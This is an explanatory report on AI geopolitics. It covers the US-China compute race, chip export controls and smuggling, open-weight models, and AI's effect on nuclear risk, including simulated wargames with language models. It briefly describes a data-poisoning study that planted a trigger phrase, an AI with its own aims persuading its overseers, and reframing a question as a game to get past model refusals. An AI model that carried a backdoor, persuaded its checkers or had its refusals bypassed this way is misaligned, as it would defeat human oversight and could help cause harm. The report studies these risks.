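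Developers can remove a propaganda site from an assistant's search results in a day, but they can't easily take it out of a trained model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. Making a model repeat a falsehood about a well-covered war would be much harder, because thousands of accurate articles contradict it. Planting false documents therefore threatens small countries and obscure disputes more than famous ones, particularly in languages with little independent journalism.

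### What AGI might change

AGI's effects on public information are conjecture. Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. AI now beats some of the best human debaters in text conversations. But the operations in the threat reports still struggle to find an audience, and greater skill at argument might not change that.

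An AGI might instead solve the distribution problem. It could run thousands of believable personas for years, and they could join local groups, make friends and build followings before mentioning politics. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) argues that coordinated agents could fake a consensus this way. Agents don't need to be AGI to try it, and the Bangladeshi operation already ran with little human supervision. But people would still have limited time to read, and platforms could use equally capable systems to look for fake accounts.

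A government might also use AGI to influence a few officials rather than the public. An official who relied on one system for intelligence assessments, as in the submarine port example, would be exposed to any bias that its developer or an intruder had introduced. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related danger that an AI with aims of its own might persuade the people responsible for checking it. Expertise would probably help, but perhaps not enough. In their experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

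## Who leads at each tier, and what leverage does the lead give?

The United States leads in frontier models and in the computing power behind them, while China leads in open-weight models and in factory robots. Neither lead automatically gives a government power over others. A supplier has leverage when its customers need something that it can stop supplying. American chipmakers and cloud companies often have this leverage, but the developer of a model that anyone can download does not.

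### Five races

In July 2025 President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). But countries are competing for several different things. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, draws on earlier work to list five races:

1. developing AGI;
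2. adopting AI across the national economy;
3. dominating the global AI ecosystem, meaning the technology that other countries build on;
4. using AI in armed forces and intelligence services;
5. avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster.

Frontier models matter most in the race to AGI, but open-weight models may matter more in the contest over the global ecosystem. Narrow systems in factories matter mainly for adoption. The table compares the standings at each tier in late 2026, using older figures where newer ones are unavailable.

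| | United States | China | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and industrial AI | Leads in driverless cars | Installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots | Install most of the rest, together with the United States |
| Frontier models | Leads | Two to nine months behind | European developers 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Meta returned with a new model in August | Leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mostly adapt foreign models, though France's Mistral makes its own |
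| Declared pursuit of AGI | An explicit goal of leading companies | A goal of some companies, while national plans stress adoption | The European Commission anticipates AGI |

The robot figure comes from Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. It is only a rough guide to AI, because many factory robots repeat the same programmed movement all day. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress more direct evidence in April. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are testing such robots on assembly lines. Chan thinks American companies have some of the best robotics models but may struggle to match China's production. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that in turning "bits into atoms" China is "most poised to completely eat our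 lunch".

Graylin put the American lead in frontier models at two to three months in spring 2026, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months in November. Part of the difference may come from the choice of test, since a model can match a rival on short questions and still fail at long tasks. The lead may also be larger than public models suggest, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries with unreleased models.

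American companies also have far more money to spend on the next model. Chan reported that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models. Zhou Li (2026), writing for a Chinese reading society, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou chose comparisons that favour China, but usage figures also suggest Chinese strength in this area. According to Graylin, developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 models from them.

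### Who has the computing power?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips linked to work together. These widely quoted figures cover only the clusters in the paper's dataset.

In a newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, Epoch AI found that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two estimates count different things, so China's share didn't necessarily fall from 15 to 10 percent. A third approach is to count chips by owner.

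| What the estimate counts | Date | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | 75 | 15 |
| Location of AI computing power supplied since 2022 | October 2026 | 72 | About 10 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | End of 2025 | 71 (five companies only) | Just over 5 |

The ownership figures come from two Epoch AI studies, one on the largest cloud and internet companies and one on chip owners more broadly. They leave out chips smuggled into China, which explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Five percent of that is about 0.9 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China to about 1.5 million, or 9 percent.

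Even that leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian outlet ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Counting chips by location therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers have been able to use.

The difference is also visible at individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's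 largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

China's main advantage is electricity. Graylin reports that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this could help China narrow the gap. With plentiful electricity, a data centre can make up for weaker chips by running more of them, but this requires manufacturing more chips.

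In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, matters more than a few months' lead in research. With more chips, a country can run more experiments at once and more AI workers, including AI researchers. The argument depends on the AI feedback loop, so it is much stronger for frontier models and AGI than for a narrow system that runs on one cheap computer.

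### How dependence becomes leverage

Few organisations can train a frontier model, and the number may shrink. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends it documents continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Most countries will therefore use models that others have trained, and how exposed they are depends on what they get from abroad.

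Suppose a tax office uses a foreign AI system to answer letters. If the office reaches a closed model over the internet, the developer can end its access the same day. If it runs an open-weight model on rented foreign computers, the cloud company can do the same, though the office can move the model to other computers if it finds them. If it also owns the chips, the service keeps running under an embargo, but the office can't expand it.

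The effect of a chip embargo accumulates slowly. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a country could buy no more chips, its share of the world total would fall to about 30 percent of its starting level after one year and about 9 percent after two. Its tax office might hardly notice, but a company there trying to train a frontier model would fall far behind.

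Private companies hold much of this leverage. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules, much as Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

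American suppliers also depend on foreign companies. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten the chip supply that the American lead depends on. It would not necessarily help China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

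### Chip export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. It aimed to limit the AI models China could train. Since then, it has both tightened and loosened its policy on finished chips.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip. A January 2026 rule allowed such sales case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that it could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, and a million of them would have increased China's computing power by roughly half. In spring, however, Graylin reported that the U.S. commerce secretary's remarks suggested none had been sold. China required its companies to get approval before buying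 them, partly because it wants a domestic chip industry. The U.S. gains no leverage from allowing sales if China won't let its companies buy the chips.

Smugglers have supplied China with many of the chips that export controls were meant to block. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide because the estimate relies mainly on public indictments and news reports. A gap in trade statistics is another sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

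Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Renting chips abroad was a simpler way around the controls because it was generally legal. A Chinese company could train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without moving them across a border. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Its export bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026).

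The US rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by a chip research firm. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reported that sellers also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. In November, the US government and American AI companies also moved to stop Chinese developers from training on the output of American models, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

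Graylin argues that the controls are failing, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls grew stricter. But Chinese developers could also use smuggled and rented chips during those years, so the narrowing is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. Chan argues that the controls have slowed China by making computing power scarce, but have also pushed it to build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology. Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more of China's market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41 percent of it in 2025.

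Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's, despite their large share of the home market. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, for a total of roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips, stacked circuits and systems that link thousands of chips, but Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

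Both assessments could be right. Controls can keep China behind at the frontier for years while speeding up the development of chips that are good enough for most other uses. They are better at delaying a rival's largest training runs than at denying it useful AI.

### What open weights do to that leverage

The leverage a lead gives depends heavily on whether the developer releases the model's weights, and two Chinese developers chose differently in autumn 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept its weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

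A foreign ministry that downloads Kimi can keep using it even if Moonshot closes, Beijing objects or Washington imposes sanctions. A ministry that uses Qwen4-Max over the internet depends on Alibaba for access, just as a user of a closed American model depends on its developer. Qwen4-Max would therefore give China more power to cut off other countries' access, although Kimi may give China more influence over what those countries build.

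Moonshot also had to decide what to leave out, since it can't take back a dangerous ability after release. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Even the restricted model gave anyone who downloaded it much more hacking ability than the previous version, which had scored 33 percent.

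Open-weight models also weaken American leverage. If an American company withdraws its model, the customer can switch to a Chinese one that is perhaps a few months behind. Zhou notes that the leading Chinese open-weight models cost a fraction as much to use as closed American ones. A few months' lag may hardly matter for translating documents or answering citizens' letters, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in a rival's software before the rival does.

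But running a free model still takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a developer compresses each one to four bits, or half a byte, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs 18 of them just to store one copy, and a large agency would need many copies. Export controls on chips therefore still limit how widely a country can use the largest open-weight models, although smaller models run on ordinary computers.

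A downloaded model also stays as it is unless someone improves it. Countries that count on a steady supply of free Chinese models are relying on a business strategy that may change, because developers could stop publishing weights when they no longer need the attention. Graylin attributes the releases mostly to commercial competition, with Alibaba seeking customers for its cloud service and DeepSeek trying to attract researchers. Alibaba has been debating whether to keep giving its models away, and judging by Qwen4-Max, it probably won't do so with its best ones.

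### Is Washington pursuing AGI while Beijing pursues adoption?

Many analysts think the US and Chinese governments have different goals in AI. The editor's introduction to Di Dongsheng's *China’s AI Strategy* contrasts America's "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" with a Chinese leadership that so far seems to prefer practical uses. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services.

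Chan first cites China's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, which aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government. AI in robots and other machines is a priority of the latest Five-Year Plan and a target for a new $138 billion investment fund. Chinese developers also put unusual effort into making models cheap to run. Kimi K3, for example, uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time.

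The official plans are stronger evidence than the engineering, because a developer that wanted AGI but had few chips would also try to get more from each chip. Chan acknowledges that scarcity explains much of the focus on efficiency, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes China's approach to both industry constraints and government policy. If Chinese developers had as many chips as their American rivals, some might behave much more like them.

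In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. This mixed picture fits the evidence better than a clean split between the US and China does.

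Several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, "a very plain idea". These are statements of intent, and neither Zhipu nor Tencent has shown a model that can train itself from start to finish.

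Communist Party publications discuss superintelligence too. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, ran a conversation about it with a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher. In mid-November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

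The warning makes it harder to maintain that Chinese leaders care only about factory robots and chatbots, since their own publications discuss machines that could escape human control. It doesn't show that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, because people also warn about things they don't intend to build. It may express only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slower development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security had listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, and that Beijing rejected American calls to slow down.

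The claim is also too simple about the United States. Companies set the goal of AGI and pay for most of the work towards it, while the Pentagon is adopting AI on a large scale by expanding Maven. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry has used the story of a race with China to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Some people who tell that story have sincere security concerns, but a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to exaggerate how close China is.

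The split therefore describes national plans fairly well but companies poorly. It could change quickly if Chinese developers obtained more chips or an American laboratory showed that AGI brought a large advantage. Stokes adds that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and experience with adoption would help it do so.

### What can middle powers gain?

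Middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan and the Gulf states want to avoid relying entirely on either the United States or China. Many of them talk of AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models, but almost none can fully achieve it.

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that Europe hosted only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. They warn that the EU may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European capacity will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. France would have 37 percent of that, or nearly 8 gigawatts, which is still less than the 9 gigawatts that a single leading cluster might use by 2030.

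Electricity prices and grid access limit where companies can build AI data centres. In April 2026, OpenAI paused a large project in north-east England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States or Finland and a grid connection could take three to eight years, according to Zhou. The Dutch company Nebius chose Finland for a 75-megawatt site that can hold 60,000 AI chips. Such a site keeps data and jobs in Europe, but it still depends on imported chips.

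A cheaper way for a government to gain some sovereignty is to adapt an open-weight model and run it on domestic computers. This won't produce the world's best system, but it keeps essential services running if a foreign company decides to withdraw access. It also lets engineers improve the model in languages that large developers neglect. A reasonable compromise is to keep a domestic system for tax records, courts and military communications, and to buy the best foreign model for work that can stop for a week without much harm.

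Some middle powers also have leverage. China can't make the most advanced chips without machines like ASML's, and the United States needs Taiwan's chip factories. But Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. Withholding ASML's machines from allies would hurt a European company and the supply of chips that Europe needs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Joining such a coalition would be most useful to a middle power if membership guaranteed access during a political dispute.

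A country can also gain from adopting AI without training any model, as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates hope to do with their high rates of use. Jackson argues that a late adopter could overtake a country that started earlier by better managing accidents, misuse and disruption, because these reduce the benefit of adoption.

Suppose country A gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to failures, for a net gain of 6. Country B starts two years later, gains 9 and loses 1, for a net gain of 8. After *t* years, A has accumulated 6*t* and B has 8(*t* − 2). They are level after eight years, and B is ahead from then on. B's advantage disappears if A learns to prevent its failures, or if the failures spread across borders and B suffers losses from them too. If A's early lead brought a lasting military advantage, B might never have time to catch up.

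Hosting data centres is a riskier way to gain, because Washington can decide who may rent the chips inside, even if the data centre is on another country's land and uses its electricity. Malaysia and Singapore attracted investment partly because foreign customers, including Chinese ones, could rent advanced chips there. After the American rule of November 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

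## Do the AI systems now in use make nuclear war more likely?

They could, but nobody has shown that they do. Governments keep their nuclear systems secret, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence consists of engineering arguments, old accidents and simulations. Narrow AI could change the risk mainly by affecting whether nuclear weapons would survive an attack and how reliably a government would detect one. Generative and foundation models could change it mainly by affecting the judgement of the people who command the weapons.

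### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country's second-strike capability usually depends on submarines, and some countries also put missiles on lorries that drive between hiding places. Both are safe only while rivals don't know where they are.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how narrow AI could threaten both mobile launchers and submarines. Drones could watch for the launchers while software combined the drones' video with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use pattern recognition to detect passing submarines.

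AI could make submarines easier to find by combining weak signals from many sensors. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a submarine is in a certain patch of sea, and each sensor is ten times as likely to report a contact if the submarine is there as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 1 percent. Three independent reports raise it to about 50 percent, and a fourth to 91 percent. Software might be able to compare every sensor's readings for every patch of ocean, which no team of analysts could do.

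Finding a mobile launcher doesn't ensure that an attacker can destroy it. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker needs half an hour to pass on its position and deliver a missile, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to ten minutes shrinks the area to about 140 square kilometres. AI can shorten the analysis but not the missile's flight time. The attacker also has to hit nearly every launcher at once. With a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is only 12 percent, and on average two survive to fire back.

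Searching the sea is harder still, because small uncrewed craft have little room for batteries, have to stay quiet to avoid detection, and can't easily send data through water. Horowitz adds that even watching known passages would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. The hiding side can also respond, for example with decoys, quieter submarines or different routes.

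These limits apply to present equipment, but general models might help engineers design better sensors and batteries. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a hypothetical tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research. Their example leaves out the other side's research, which could use the same general models to make submarines quieter. Sea trials would also take time, however quickly AI produced designs.

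If a government believes that a rival can track its submarines or missiles, it may feel pressure in a crisis to launch its missiles before it loses them, even if the belief is wrong. An exaggerated claim about a new detection system could therefore do some of the same damage as a system that works.

### False alarms and shorter decisions

In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Oko didn't use machine learning, but people who argue for keeping a person between a warning and a response usually cite this case.

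Engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated nuclear attacks, because there are no recordings of real ones, and nobody could be sure how it would react to something the simulations left out. An adversary might also hack it or feed it false signals. In his Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz replied that human operators learn from the same simulated data, and that a missile launch is a fairly distinct event. He also considers some AI in early warning inevitable, because nuclear commanders rely partly on sensors that conventional forces also use.

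Even a very accurate system would produce false alarms. If it checked the sky once a minute and wrongly reported an attack once in every million checks, it would raise a false alarm about every two years. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false.

A person who checks the alarms is still subject to automation bias, so an officer in Petrov's position might accept a false warning. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American forces fired on friendly aircraft partly because of misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of targets.

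Better warning could instead calm a crisis. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officials spend ten of them confirming the launch. If AI halves the confirmation time, the leader has 25 minutes to decide instead of 20. Software could also check an alarm against data from other sensors and reveal a fault sooner.

AI could also help governments verify that a rival isn't preparing for war. A system that counts submarines in port or launchers in their garages can show that nothing unusual is happening, and can help inspectors check whether a country is keeping to an arms agreement. But software that tracks launchers well enough to provide this reassurance may also help an attacker target them.

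AI can also raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up conventional war. A government that expects AI-assisted forces to destroy its command posts within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. It may also authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both policies make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also make accidental war more likely.

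The Soviet Union took steps towards automating nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Such a system would understandably appeal to a government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

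### Which countries would take the risk?

Horowitz mainly argues that the more confident a country is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A country with many well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real, even in a fast-moving war. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons. Autocrats may also be drawn to automation because a disloyal officer might refuse an order that software would carry out.

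Governments are less inclined to automate their nuclear responses when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. If narrow AI makes submarines and other nuclear weapons easier to find, it would weaken that confidence. The countries with the fewest places to hide their missiles would be the first to face both the greater vulnerability and the stronger incentive to automate.

Russia fits the theory less well. It has a large nuclear arsenal, but in 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its leaders consider its conventional forces weaker than America's. That is plausible, and it would mean that confidence in retaliation isn't the only thing that matters. He adds that uncrewed nuclear submarines or bombers might make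 a small arsenal more secure, because they could stay on patrol for very long periods. But nobody on board could make a judgement in a crisis.

Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new, because people trust it too much. After some accidents they trust it too little and may ignore a correct finding that an alarm is false. With experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do. This has happened with many technologies, but nuclear warning may be a difficult case because operators never see a real attack and so get little feedback. New software could also make their experience out of date. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test his theory.

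*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements do not rule out using language models to write the assessments and options given to those people.

### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test of such models in 2024. They used five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to play the leaders of eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the research mentions an older finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were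 more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Several experiments in 2026 used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders. Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models to recommend a course of action in short written scenarios. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of the question changes the advice. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a small game after reading Payne's results.

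| Experiment | Task | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a crisis against another model | 3 models, 7 scenarios, 21 games, 329 turns | In 95 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | 8 models, 76 crisis scenarios, 5 runs per prompt | In under 2 percent of answers |
| Touchent | Advise a country that wants to win and can't suffer retaliation | 9 models, 3 situations, 4 languages, 30 runs of each combination | From 0 to 100 percent of runs |
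| League and Dawson | Handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers | 3 versions, a few runs each | None until one side had a fixed goal |

Results this far apart can't all measure a general tendency of language models to start nuclear wars, and much of the difference comes from the rules.

In Payne's game, both models chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 percent of games. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time.

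But the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won immediately, before its rival could retaliate on the next turn. The game treated a threat to destroy cities as much weaker unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The instructions for one scenario included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The game therefore left out much of the effect of second-strike capability, which is supposed to make a nuclear attack a losing move.

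The 95 percent figure may also be slightly too high, because it appears to cover every action above a certain point on Payne's scale, and two of those actions are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the design of this rule and Payne's interpretation of it.

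League and Dawson's game supports the suspicion about rules. Their models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The result is closer to a counterexample than a replication, because League and Dawson changed both the goals and the way models made moves, and ran each version only a few times. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effects of the two changes.

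*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation, that models learn from writing that favours escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained on a great deal of writing about threats may make them mostly when the game rewards them.

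### Small changes, different advice

GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline. In Payne's open-ended games, it reached the level he counted as tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time. A tester who saw only the open-ended games might have called the model dangerously passive.

Touchent found that language can matter as much as the situation. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When the model was already winning and the strike was unnecessary, the rates were 40 percent in English and 0 percent in Japanese. In a separate test, telling the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt reduced strike recommendations from 93 to 37 percent. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned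 moral costs that the prompt had left out. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings in the training data is the reason, but couldn't inspect that data.

Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs, whatever the language. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the instructions presented the decision as a board game and said that the opponent couldn't retaliate. Touchent chose this framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals are also evidence about real use, but a user can easily get around them by calling the question a game.

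In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models on average recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some models cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the country, at most about 8 percentage points.

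### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

These percentages don't measure the probability that a real adviser would help start a war. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. A president has advisers who disagree, allies to consult and a reason to be afraid. A model in a defence ministry would also have its own instructions and access to other documents, and it would usually write a report or compare options instead of ordering a strike. Jensen and colleagues tested the models without such instructions or documents and had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

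Lamparth and colleagues compared models with humans in an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear advice.

The tests are more useful as a check on reliability. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of crisis prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation.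 That officer may not know that others got different advice.

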